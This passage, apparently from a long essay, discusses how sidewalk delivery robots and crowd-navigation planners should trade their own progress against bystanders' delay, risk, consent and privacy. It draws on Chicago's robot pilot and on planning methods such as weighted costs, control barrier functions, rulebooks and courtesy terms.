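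*Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) describes a planner that picks the most probable combination of paths and starts the robot along its path.

Trautman tested this in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology during busy hours, over 488 runs. In crowds of nearly one person per square meter, the best version of the joint planner performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that predicted each person's movements separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excessive caution can be dangerous as well as slow. In one run, a robot that didn't expect people to make room swerved so far to avoid them that it hit a wall.

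A joint planner gets a robot through by relying on people to make room. That was reasonable in a cafeteria full of students, but a wheelchair user or a blind person may be unable to move as predicted. This reliance also risks creating a feedback loop. If a company trained its prediction model on recordings from Seoul, where people nearly always give way, its robots would predict that people will give way, and people would then have to do so even more often. The planner should therefore rely only on small adjustments, and the robot should still be able to stop in time if nobody makes them.

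A robot can also stall because it has lost its position, which is not a prediction problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that people in a dense crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out where it is. A lost robot needs a different remedy from one that can find no safe path.

### Do people take advantage of a robot that yields?

If robots always stop for people, people may learn to ignore them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) makes this argument about driverless cars using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. They have much less reason to wait for a car that reliably stops.

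Suppose going first saves a pedestrian 5 seconds, a collision would be as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, and the chance that the machine fails to yield is p. Going first is worthwhile on average if:

(1 − p) × 5 > p × 1,000

This holds when p is below 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. A machine that yields 999 times out of 1,000 has a p of 0.1%, well below that limit, so this pedestrian should always go first.

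The threshold depends heavily on how much a collision would hurt.

| Cost of a collision to the pedestrian | Going first pays if the robot fails to yield less often than |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds (a bruise) | 4.8% |
| 1,000 seconds | 0.5% |
| 20,000 seconds (a broken hip) | 0.025% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't try to make pedestrians wary of its robots. A fit adult who expects only a bruise would give way only if the robots failed to yield about once in 20 encounters. An older person who might break a hip would give way even if they failed about once in 2,000. Deterrence would therefore take the most space from the people a collision would hurt most.

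Millard-Ball did not see the pedestrians' advantage as only a problem. The 2016 blog post about the research, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, suggested that planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or with streets designed more for people on foot. Pedestrians already have the right to go first on a sidewalk, so using that right is hardly exploitation, though blocking a robot on purpose comes closer.

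People do step in front of robots deliberately, but the studies give little sign that they do it to save time. Yu and colleagues saw six people do it, one of whom pretended to tie a shoelace. In San José, getting in a robot's way, deliberately or not, was the second most common reaction after taking pictures. Students there saw people step in front of robots out of curiosity, but only rarely saw anyone keep doing it. Some of this may fade as the robots become familiar, but pedestrians in Seoul still sometimes blocked them playfully after more than a year of operation.

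### When yielding leaves the robot stuck

Always giving way slows a robot down even if nobody abuses it. If the robot waits 5 seconds at each of 20 encounters per kilometer, every kilometer takes 100 seconds longer. With 60 encounters per kilometer, it takes five minutes longer.

The delay grows much faster when a robot has to cross a steady stream of people. Suppose they pass at random at a rate of λ per second, and the robot needs a gap of T seconds. A standard formula from traffic engineering gives the average wait:

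W = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ − T

At the busiest site in Arizona, an average of 244 pedestrians passed every 15 minutes. If they all crossed its path, a robot that needs a 4-second gap would wait about 3 seconds. In the busiest 15 minutes, 938 pedestrians passed, which would raise the wait to nearly a minute. These waits are probably overestimates, because real pedestrians often walk in groups, which leaves longer gaps. But the sharp increase explains how a robot can work smoothly all morning and then get stuck when classes end.

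The best argument for letting robots be a little assertive is that a robot that always gives way can stall. People cross a busy stream of pedestrians by edging forward, so that others see where they want to go and adjust slightly. A robot could do the same at very low speed, stopping whenever someone doesn't adjust. Its customer would benefit, and bystanders might too, because a stalled robot is an obstacle. At the airport, one cleaning robot got stuck in front of a gate while passengers were leaving a plane, and blocked their way until a supervisor drove it off.

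Drivers have similar trouble with robots that wait too long. Yu and colleagues describe a robot at an uncontrolled intersection that showed no sign of crossing, yet three of the five drivers who approached stopped for it. In other videos, drivers reversed or moved away because they thought their car was in the robot's path. A robot that isn't ready to cross should wait well back from the curb so that drivers don't think it is about to go.

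A stalled robot that blocks people should get out of their way, but that often doesn't require them to let it go first. If it can back up or move to the edge of the sidewalk, it should. Edging forward makes sense when the robot has nowhere to retreat to, or when it is waiting beside a stream of pedestrians that shows no sign of thinning out. Even then, it should edge forward only where people have room to adjust, and never towards someone who may be unable to move aside.

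### Robots that ask people to move

A robot can also ask for room. The robots in Seoul play their recorded request or sound a horn, but only when a person blocks their path. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* reports that they do neither for dogs, banners, boxes or other robots. In effect, the software treats a person as an obstacle that can be told to move. People sometimes tell the robots to move, too. A woman handing out flyers at a crossroads gestured at an approaching robot and said, "Move along quickly."

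People in the Seoul fieldwork complied with the robot's recorded request, but nobody compared it with the horn or with silence, so many of them might have moved anyway. The Arizona pedestrians mostly swerved around robots that only chirped at close range. A company could find out whether asking helps by having its robots choose at random between a polite request, a horn and silence whenever they are blocked. If 60% of people move for a silent robot and 75% for one that asks, about 150 encounters of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. The company should also ask people how they felt, because a horn might clear the way fastest and annoy them most.

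People seem to care whether a robot is polite. In the TikTok videos, all eight people whom a robot thanked for their help answered with something like "you're welcome". Viewers mostly liked robots that spoke, but a few objected to requests that seemed rude, and one wrote, "Not even a please, it can wait." Kiwibot's robots can display an angry face when someone blocks them, which is odd because that person has the right to go first.

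Even a polite request to move does not work for everyone. A deaf person won't hear it, a blind person may not know which way to step, and a wheelchair user may have nowhere to go. If the law requires the robot to yield, the robot is also asking pedestrians to give up their right of way. A robot should therefore ask only after it has stopped and found no way to go around or back up. It should ask once, and if nobody moves, it should wait or call a remote operator.

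## Does it matter that bystanders never consented?

In Chicago, people who order food can opt out of robot delivery entirely, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). Bystanders such as Ainsley Harris have no similar way to avoid the robots. Harris, who walks around Lincoln Park with a stroller, a labradoodle and a young child on a bike, first found them "kind of cute", but soured on them as more appeared on the neighborhood's narrow sidewalks.

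Nobody could ask every bystander for permission. A robot that meets 20 people per kilometer would have to stop and ask 20 times, and a single refusal would bar it from the street. The same rule would stop joggers and cyclists. So either robots don't need individual consent, or something else has to stand in for it.

The lack of consent matters more because bystanders bear risk and inconvenience while most of the benefits go to customers and companies. The companies reply that everyone gains from having fewer cars. In Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, a Serve spokesperson said the robots help replace the two-ton cars that handle about 90% of last-mile deliveries. At 30 miles per hour, such a car has well over 1,000 times the kinetic energy of a 45 kg robot at full speed, so replacing car trips could make a neighborhood safer. But a robot that replaces a bicycle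 courier does much less for pedestrians, and even one that replaces a car takes up sidewalk space that the car did not.

### A two-minute delay

Suppose a district has 50,000 residents, 500 of whom use wheelchairs. Robots make 2,000 deliveries a day there, each $2 cheaper than before, but they delay each wheelchair user by two minutes a day. These numbers are invented.

Customers save $4,000 a day. The wheelchair users together lose 1,000 minutes, worth about $333 at $20 an hour. A cost-benefit analysis that only compares totals therefore favors the robots by 12 to 1, even though each wheelchair user loses about 12 hours a year so that other people can pay less for lunch.

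### The ordinary traffic of a street

One answer is that anyone who uses a street accepts its ordinary traffic. Pedestrians put up with joggers, dogs and hand carts without being asked, and others put up with pedestrians in return. If every new kind of traffic, as bicycles once were, needed the consent of the people already there, those people would in effect control who uses the street. A delivery robot is also not obviously worse than what pedestrians already accept, since a 75 kg jogger at 3 m/s has about three times the kinetic energy of a 45 kg robot at its top speed.

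Using a street shows acceptance of the robots on it only if people could reasonably do otherwise. The philosopher David Hume made this objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A wheelchair user who has to get to work has little more choice about using the sidewalk.

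The risk is also unequal. Joggers can get hurt in a collision too, and most people can go jogging, but a robot company faces no risk of bodily injury. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should be able to recover damages when someone exposes them to more risk than they impose in return. That seems right for robots, even when they operate carefully.

On this view, the two-minute delay is acceptable if it resembles the delays that café tables and delivery crates already cause. Wheelchair users could answer that they already lose more time to such obstacles than anyone else does. The argument establishes that a robot wrongs nobody just by being on the sidewalk, but it doesn't justify adding to a burden that falls mainly on one small group. A company also shouldn't be able to make its robots "ordinary" just by deploying a lot of them.

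### Permission from a city

Streets belong to the public, so perhaps the public can consent collectively. Cities already decide where buses run and how fast cars may go, and those decisions bind people who voted against them. Collective consent is fairer than letting the most determined objector decide for everyone, provided that people know what they are deciding, those affected get a hearing, and the city can reverse the decision.

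Chicago's city council approved a pilot program for delivery robots in September 2022. In the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022), the transportation commissioner, Gia Biagi, promised to assess whether the robots could work "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Taken literally, that standard is so strict that a program would fail it by delaying wheelchair users two minutes a day.

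The city issued two-year permits and described them as non-renewable. But in May 2025, McDevitt reported in The Daily Line that a council committee was due to consider renewing the permit and allowing advertising on the robots. The pilot now ends after May 2027 unless the council acts. An end date is a good safeguard because the city must ask for permission again, but it loses its value if extensions become routine.

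Josh Robertson, whose family had to step out of a robot's way, started the petition against the pilot in summer 2025. By 17 February 2026, it had signers from over 55 ZIP codes, according to its website, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) quotes Robertson as wanting a pause rather than a ban, until the city releases data on safety and accessibility, holds a public hearing on jobs, and sets clear rules. The two responsible city departments review monthly reports from both companies. Residents can't give informed consent, even collectively, without seeing the information in such reports.

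Coco and Serve also sought local permission to expand across the 1st Ward, one of the 50 districts that each elect a council member. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting with residents and both companies on 2 February 2026, and surveyed the ward. *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (La Spata, 2026) reports that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with further expansion. La Spata refused the expansion but did not ask Coco to leave the small area east of Wood Street where it already operated.

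Almost 500 people answered, according to Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots*. A Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents, so that is fewer than one in 100. If the alderman had picked 500 people at random and all had replied, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But the respondents chose to take part, and people angry about robots are more likely to fill in a form about them.

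Suppose strong opponents were k times as likely to respond as everyone else. If q is their share of the responses, their share of the ward is:

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

| How likely strong opponents were to respond, compared with others | Share of the ward strongly opposed |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 84% |
| Twice as likely | 72% |
| 5 times | 51% |
| 10 times | 34% |

The survey therefore can't establish that most of the ward strongly opposed expansion. It shows that about 400 people did, and an alderman can use their comments to decide which problems to look into. La Spata's refusal was still reasonable, because strong opposition from even a third of a ward is a lot for a service that residents had not asked for.

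Silence is also poor evidence of consent. Bill Conway, whose 34th Ward was an early testing ground, told Axios he had received "only a handful of questions from residents". Residents who didn't ask may have been content, or they may not have known whom to ask. In San José, students working with Alexander also questioned people on the street, using a protocol from the city. Street surveys reach people who would never fill in an online form, but they miss anyone who now avoids the street.

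The main problem with collective consent is that a majority can outvote the people who bear the burden, and better surveys would not solve it. In the imagined district, wheelchair users are 1% of the population. A representative sample of 500 would include about five of them, and they would lose the vote if everyone else wanted cheaper delivery. Democratic permission is enough for burdens that everyone shares, but when a burden falls on a small group, that group also needs rights that a majority can't vote away. The Americans with Disabilities Act, the federal law against disability discrimination, exists partly for this reason.

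### The street as a test site

Government Technology reports that after the two bus shelter crashes in March 2026, Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by letting the city see what works and what needs improvement. That describes a test, which raises the question of whether the people around the robots are test subjects.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a patient arrives unconscious and can't consent. US rules allow some emergency trials without consent if the treatment offers the patients themselves a prospect of benefit. Researchers must consult the community beforehand, announce the trial publicly and publish its results. An independent committee must also monitor the data. For other research, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research wouldn't be practical without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants'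 rights or welfare.

A company piloting robots in public could adopt most of these safeguards. Before launch, an independent board would review the company's plan and set the level of harm at which the trial must stop. The company would publish the results even if they were bad. These requirements are reasonable when a company tests an immature product on people who can't refuse, particularly when it profits from what it learns.

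Companies can object that they update their software constantly. If every update counted as research on human subjects, every new version of a car's brakes or a phone's map would too. US research rules also apply mainly to studies meant to produce general knowledge, and product testing often has no such aim. A simple answer is to require the safeguards for as long as the city calls the program a pilot, and again for any major change, such as a higher top speed.

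An ethics board would probably let the imagined district run its trial for a few months, since a two-minute delay is a small harm. It would want the company to measure the delay and explain why it fell mostly on one group. But the comparison with research stops being useful when the trial ends. If a mature robot still delayed wheelchair users by two minutes, they would be no better off, even though the robot was no longer an experiment.

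### A fair system of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a test that still applies after the trial in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. If that right were absolute, ordinary life would be impossible, because nobody could drive a car. Hansson therefore allows exceptions when people exchange risks. I can accept the risk from your driving because you accept the risk from mine, and we can also trade different kinds of risk. He concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if, and only if, the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

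This differs from cost-benefit analysis because a large gain for customers can't make up for a loss to someone else. La Spata came close to this idea after the crashes when he asked, "What does the city gain? What do our residents gain?" Hansson's criterion goes further because it applies to each exposed person, not only to residents as a whole.

Hansson wrote about risk, but the same reasoning applies to delay. A wheelchair user in the imagined district loses time worth about $243 a year. Ordering a delivery every week saves $104 a year, so even a wheelchair user who does that is worse off. Breaking even would take about 122 deliveries a year, or more than two a week. The program therefore fails the test for most wheelchair users.

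The program could pass with some changes. A levy of 17 cents on each delivery would cover the full $333 a day, or about $122,000 a year, and customers would still save $1.83 per order. If a curb ramp costs $10,000, the levy would pay for 12 a year. Wheelchair users would benefit overall once the new ramps saved them more than two minutes a day. Preventing the delay would be better still, for instance by keeping robots off the narrowest sidewalks.

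The criterion's weak point is the word "system". Almost no robot would pass if the system is a single robot trip, but almost any would if it is modern life as a whole, because wheelchair users benefit from roads, hospitals and much else that involves risk. The sensible choice is to define the system as what the decision-makers can change, which here is the city's robot program, including its fees and what the city spends them on. With this definition, Hansson's criterion handles the two-minute case better than the alternatives, because it can be used to identify who loses and what would put that right.

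### Help for stuck robots

Bystanders sometimes help the robots too. Axios reported that some passers-by helped free robots stuck in Chicago's snow. These people consented, because they could have walked on, and some probably enjoyed it. Serve gives each robot a name and, according to its spokesperson, a personality, which may make people more willing to help.

Help from strangers becomes a problem if a company comes to depend on it. Suppose sending an employee to free a robot costs $20, and strangers free ten robots a day. Over a 100-day winter, they save the company $20,000, and it has less reason to buy better tires or hire enough staff. Lifting a heavy robot on ice can also injure someone. And if the robot is stuck on a curb ramp, a wheelchair user who needs the ramp can't ignore it.

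A company should therefore plan its staffing as if no stranger will ever help its robots. The robots shouldn't plead with passers-by, and the company should log each rescue by a stranger as a failure of the robot, even if the stranger was happy to help.

### Cameras

A robot can also record people who never agreed to it. On 9 October 2026, two Chicago residents filed proposed class actions against Coco and Serve under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before collecting biometric identifiers such as scans of face or hand geometry. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face* that the plaintiffs allege the robots' cameras and laser sensors measured their faces and hands as they picked up their orders. They also allege that Coco shares data with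 OpenAI for AI training and that Serve licenses its data to others.

Both companies deny the claims. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says it doesn't use its data to identify individuals.

These lawsuits are mainly about customers. A Coco robot delivered groceries to Mitchell Breidinger, and a Serve robot delivered meals to Barry Schain. Breidinger had to stand about a meter from the sensors while entering a PIN, according to Tech Times UK's *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the companies may link such scans to names, addresses and orders. Even they may have had little choice. According to TechRadar's *'Sidewalk surveillance'*, both men say they never requested a robot, which suggests that the opt-out is easy to miss or doesn't always work.

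The complaints cover passers-by only because they also allege that the robots scan people on sidewalks. Passers-by could find their claim harder to win, since they placed no order that would let the company link their faces to their names. The act also excludes photographs, so a court may have to decide whether a robot's laser measurements of a passing face count as a scan of face geometry.

If they do count, companies would have to stop making such scans, because they can ask a customer for written consent in an app but can't ask everyone on a sidewalk. The act also allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $10 million for 10,000 passers-by. Illinois would then treat biometric data much more strictly than bodily risk, which a robot may impose on a stranger without asking.

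Other uses of the recordings need limits too. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* mentions that Serve gave footage from a robot to Los Angeles police in 2023. But deleting all footage immediately would hurt bystanders, because video can show what happened when a robot knocks someone down. A reasonable compromise is to keep the footage from just before and after any contact or complaint, and to blur or quickly delete the rest.

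### What this means for the design

A planner that gives the same weight to delaying a pedestrian for ten seconds as to delaying a customer for ten seconds is hard to defend, because only the customer asked for the robot. Equal weight would be justified if using a street meant accepting robots, since bystanders would then need no special weight beyond the ordinary duty of care.

Collective consent requires a local veto. Honoring one is technically easy, because a company can remove a ward or a single street from its robots' map. A city could also give a veto to people in places where many would find robots hard to avoid, such as the block around a care home. Hansson's criterion calls for compensating people whom the program leaves worse off. Ramps and wider sidewalks are better compensation than cash, because paying individuals would mean registering them and tracking how long robots delayed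 them.

Research ethics suggests a cap on what a robot may impose on anyone. A company can limit the delay in each encounter and the number of robots on each street without having the robots recognize individuals. If a wheelchair user's day goes from twelve encounters of ten seconds to six of five seconds, the total delay falls from two minutes to 30 seconds. Enforcing a daily limit for each wheelchair user, say 30 seconds, would require the robots to recognize the same person from one encounter to the next, which privacy law should discourage.

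The cap should come first because it protects people who would be outvoted and whom money may not fully compensate. A city should still be able to refuse robots that meet the cap, but it should not be able to waive the cap because most residents want cheaper deliveries.

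## How is the trade between progress and bystanders written into a robot?

A cap on what a robot may impose on bystanders has no effect until an engineer expresses it in a form the robot's planner can calculate. The four main ways to do this are weighted sums, hard constraints, ranked rules, and penalties for what the robot changes in other people's lives. The same encounter can end differently under each.

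Suppose scaffolding narrows a sidewalk to 1.6 m for a stretch of 10 m. A robot 0.6 m wide arrives at one end at 2 m/s, just as a pedestrian 0.5 m wide enters at the other end, walking at 1.3 m/s. If they pass each other inside, the gap between them is at most 0.5 m. The robot has three options.

| Option | Robot's delay | Pedestrian's delay | Pedestrian's discomfort, 0 to 10 | Chance of a collision |
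|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course at 2 m/s | 0 s | 3 s | 6 | 1 in 500 |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s and keep to the edge | 4 s | 1 s | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Wait outside, where the sidewalk is wide | 8 s | 0 s | 0 | Almost none |

The robot's delays follow from the speeds and the length of the passage. The other numbers are invented.

### Adding everything up

The simplest cost function is a weighted sum:

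J = w₁ × T + w₂ × D + w₃ × P

T is the robot's delay in seconds, D is the pedestrian's discomfort and P is the chance of a collision. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts, and the planner picks the option with the lowest J.

With weights of 1, 0.5 and 100, the total penalty is 3.2 for holding course, 5.0 for slowing down and 8.0 for waiting, so the robot holds course. If the engineer raises the weight on discomfort above about 0.95, the robot slows down, and above 2 it waits.

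If a robot's planner gives a collision a weight of 100 and each second of delay a weight of 1, one collision counts as much as 100 seconds of delay. The planner will therefore take a shortcut that saves 10 seconds whenever the chance of a collision is below 10%. Few engineers would defend that policy, but it is easy to miss in a list of weights, where 100 against 1 may look cautious.

Pricing delay and collisions in money makes the exchange rate between them easier to judge. Knox, Allievi and colleagues suggest this for driverless cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They point out that US officials already price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million per life saved in 2020. If a second of delay costs 0.56 cents ($20 an hour), a collision that does $50,000 of harm is as bad as about 9 million seconds of delay. Saving 10 seconds then justifies a collision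 chance of up to about 1 in 900,000.

The weight on a collision also has to depend on speed. If every collision counts as 9 million seconds, passing slowly comes to a total of 185 seconds and the robot always waits. But most contacts at 0.5 m/s would probably leave a bruise at worst, unless the person fell. If the average harm at that speed is $200, or 36,000 seconds, the total for passing slowly drops to 5.7 seconds and it becomes the best option again.

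The weights should also depend on the robot's errand, as with the hospital robot rushing a drug to a doctor. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) add that a robot has less reason to pass people at speed when it is only returning to its base to recharge. If a delivery robot's delay on its way home counts for 0.1 per second instead of 1, and the other weights stay the same, the robot waits for the pedestrian.

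A sum also doesn't count anything the engineer leaves out. The formula above has no term for the pedestrian's delay, so a robot gets no penalty for standing still on a curb ramp while a wheelchair user waits in the road.

### Hard limits

A hard constraint takes some harms out of the exchange altogether. The planner still minimizes delay, but only among the options that meet the limits:

minimize T, subject to g ≥ 0.3 + 0.4v and P ≤ 1/10,000

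The first limit is the earlier clearance rule for thin and medium crowds, where g is the clearance and v is the speed. Holding course breaks both limits, because it requires 1.1 m of clearance when only 0.5 m is available and has a collision chance of 1 in 500. Slowing to 0.5 m/s requires exactly 0.5 m, so the robot slows down. If the rule required a fixed clearance of 1.2 m, slowing down would break it too, and the robot would wait.

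Nothing makes the planner do better than the limits require. If the robot could leave someone 0.8 m of space instead of 0.5 m by taking one more second, it would still leave 0.5 m.

The risk allowed in each encounter also adds up. With 20 encounters per kilometer, a robot that ran the full permitted collision risk of 1 in 10,000 each time would hit somebody about once every 500 km. Over the nearly 30,000 miles that Coco's and Serve's robots travelled in Chicago in 2025, that would mean almost 100 collisions. A city should therefore ask for a limit per kilometer as well.

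A minimum distance is useless if the robot starts braking too late to keep it. Control barrier functions deal with this by limiting how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the method, which works like this in a simple case:

1. The engineer defines a margin h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a minimum distance of 0.5 m, h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance to the person.
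2. The robot must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −a × h, where a is a constant. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out.
3. A filter checks each command from the planner. If a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest one that doesn't.

Suppose a is 1 per second and someone is standing in the passage. The robot may approach at 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m away and at 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, and it has to stop at 0.5 m. If the person is walking towards it at 1.3 m/s, their speed counts towards the limit too, so the robot has to stop by the time they are 1.8 m apart and back away if the person comes closer.

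The filter changes nothing when the robot is far from people, so it adds little delay. Ames and colleagues also give a proof that a robot which starts inside the limit and always meets the condition will stay inside it. If noise pushes the robot over the limit, the same condition steers it back. But the proof is about a mathematical model in which the robot knows where everything is, and the Serve robot that hit a bus shelter did not.

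The filter can also leave a robot stuck short of its destination, the problem named in the title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). If someone stands directly between the robot and its destination, the smallest safe change to a command to drive forward may be to stop, and the robot then stays there until the person moves.

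### When every option breaks a limit

Suppose the planner has a fixed minimum clearance of 1.2 m, and the robot is already 3 m into the passage when the pedestrian enters. Somebody else is walking behind the robot, so it can't back out. Whatever it does, the clearance will be at most 0.5 m, so the planner can't find a motion that meets the limit.

Engineers usually respond by softening the constraint with a slack variable s, the amount by which the robot may miss the limit:

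g ≥ 1.2 − s, with a penalty of w × s added to the cost

In the passage, the slack s is 0.7 m whether the robot stops, slows down or keeps going. All three options therefore carry the same penalty, so the robot chooses the one with the least delay and continues at 2 m/s. This rule allows the worst option, even though it seemed stricter than the speed-dependent one. Under the speed-dependent rule, the robot would slow to 0.5 m/s and need no slack.

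Slack also brings back the exchange rate. If nobody is behind the robot, it can back out and wait, which takes about 9 seconds longer than driving on. The planner will do this only if w is more than about 13 per meter (9/0.7).

*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which describes a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, adds slack to the planner's limits, with a large penalty for using it, and reports how often the planner needed it. Companies that run sidewalk robots should keep the same count, because it would show where their robots can't keep their own limits. If the ballbot's planner still finds no solution, the robot continues with its previous plan. That plan met the limits when the planner made it, but the people nearby may have changed direction since.

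*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses slack for uncrewed boats, which wind and currents can push too close together. The method relaxes only the constraints that cause the conflict, and a high penalty on the slack tends to make the boats move apart aggressively. That is sensible on open water, but on a sidewalk a sudden swerve away from one person could take the robot into another.

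*EvoPlan* (2026) shows in simulation that a robot may stop keeping its distance from people as a space gets more crowded. The robot ran errands in a virtual factory among up to 50 walking people. With ten people, it kept at least about 1 m away and hit nobody. With more than about 20, there was often no route outside a 1.2 m zone around each person, and the robot passed closer to people to keep moving. With 50, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run, although there was only one person for every 24 m² of floor. A fallback that slowed the robot as it got closer to people would probably have made those collisions rarer and gentler.

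### Ranked rules

Engineers can decide beforehand which rule should give way, instead of letting a planner relax whichever limit carries the smallest penalty. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a company that developed self-driving cars, did this. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A "rulebook" puts the rules in order of priority.

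When the rules are fully ranked, the planner compares two outcomes by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ, so lower rules only break ties. The planner can always choose an option, because even if every option breaks a rule, one of them is the least bad.

| Priority | Rule | Hold course | Slow down | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision chance above 1 in 10,000 | 0.19 points over | 0 | 0 |
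| 2 | Clearance below 0.3 + 0.4v | 0.6 m short | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Robot's delay | 0 s | 4 s | 8 s |

In the passage, the first rule eliminates holding course. (The 0.19 is in percentage points.) Slowing down and waiting tie on the first two rules, so the robot chooses the one with less delay, which is slowing down. No saving in delay could make up for a clearance 1 cm short.

That strictness can keep the robot from moving at all. If the first rule counted any chance of a collision, waiting would rank above slowing down, and staying in the depot would rank above both. The threshold of 1 in 10,000 prevents this, but somebody has to choose it, so a ranking still requires a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

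A rule lower down the list can also make a robot get stuck. If the second rule requires a fixed clearance of 1.2 m, the robot waits for every pedestrian, and it waits indefinitely if people keep coming. The ranking itself causes this wait, so better predictions wouldn't solve it, even though it looks like the freezing robot problem.

Censi and colleagues use a rule against being blocked to keep a car from getting stuck behind a stationary vehicle. In their example, this rule ranks above both keeping to the lane and leaving clearance, so stopping behind the vehicle is the worst option. If lane keeping ranks second, the car squeezes past inside its lane, but if clearance ranks second, it crosses the line to leave more room.

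Copying that order on a sidewalk would be a mistake, because the obstacle may be a person, and the order would then rank the robot's progress above that person's space. A better rule would require a robot that has waited for, say, 30 seconds to turn back or call a remote operator.

The order can also protect the company while putting other people at greater risk. In another test, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 m ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved, which gave it more distance to brake. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above other collisions, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle coming the wrong way. A sidewalk robot should rank injuries by how bad they are, regardless of who is to blame.

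Engineers can still use weights in a rulebook by giving two rules the same rank and combining them into a weighted sum. This is a sensible way to treat comfort and delay after the safety rules ranked above them have been applied.

### Counting what changes for other people

None of these formulas asks whether the robot is the reason for a pedestrian's trouble. Someone stuck behind a slow stroller would lose time even if the robot were not there. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, charge the robot only for the trouble it adds:

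C = C_self + λ × max(0, H − H_alt)

C_self is the robot's own cost, such as delay. H is the other person's cost under the robot's plan, and H_alt is the lowest cost that person could have had in a comparison world. The weight λ sets how much courtesy counts. Because of the "max", the robot gets no credit for leaving someone better off than in the comparison world, so it can't offset one person's delay by helping another.

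Sun and colleagues try three comparison worlds. The robot could be absent, it could do everything possible to help, or it could simply carry on as before. If costs in the passage are seconds of delay and λ is 3, the totals are:

| Comparison world | Hold course | Slow down | Wait | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 9 | 7 | 8 | Slow down |
| Robot helps as much as it can | 9 | 7 | 8 | Slow down |
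| Robot carries on at 2 m/s | 0 | 4 | 8 | Hold course |

In the last row, the pedestrian would lose 3 seconds anyway, so the robot adds no delay by barging through, and there is nothing to penalize however large λ is. Sun and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated junction. Their "courteous" car went first when they compared its plan with the car carrying on as it was, and gave way when they used either of the other comparisons. A company could truthfully call both versions courteous, so a city should ask which comparison the company uses.

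λ is the number of seconds the robot will give up to save a pedestrian one second of delay, measured against a walk with no robot present. The robot holds course when λ is below 2, slows down when it is between 2 and 4, and waits when it is above 4. A planner that values the robot's time and the pedestrian's equally (λ = 1) therefore holds course. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might set λ higher than human drivers do, particularly for cars with no passengers. The same argument applies to delivery robots, since they carry no passengers.

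They also tested whether people drive this way, using 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of the lane changes, one with a courtesy term and one without, and the one with the term reproduced the other 53 better. But their planner was courteous to only one person at a time. With a high enough λ, it reversed to block another car so that the driver it was accommodating could get past. On a sidewalk, a robot might make room for one pedestrian by getting in another's way.

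### The world without the robot

The fairest baseline for bystanders is what each person would have done with no robot present. Nobody can observe this, so a planner needs a model to predict it. But a person may already have changed course by the time the robot starts to track them, and the model would then treat the detour as their normal path.

One shortcut is to assume what people want. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) penalizes an automated car by the square of the difference between a human driver's speed and the speed limit, assuming drivers want to travel at the limit. A sidewalk version could replace the limit with a normal walking pace of 1.3 m/s. This would be easy to calculate, but it would penalize the robot whenever someone chose to walk more slowly.

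Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, train a model on real encounters instead. It predicts a pedestrian's path twice, once with the robot carrying out its plan and once with the robot stopping where it is. The perturbation cost is the average squared distance between the two paths over the next eight steps:

J = (1/8) × Σ (path if the robot stops − path if the robot carries on)²

A second cost, for personal space, applies when the robot comes within 0.45 m of the person. The researchers set the weights at 10 for the perturbation cost and 100 for the personal-space cost after watching how well the robot navigated.

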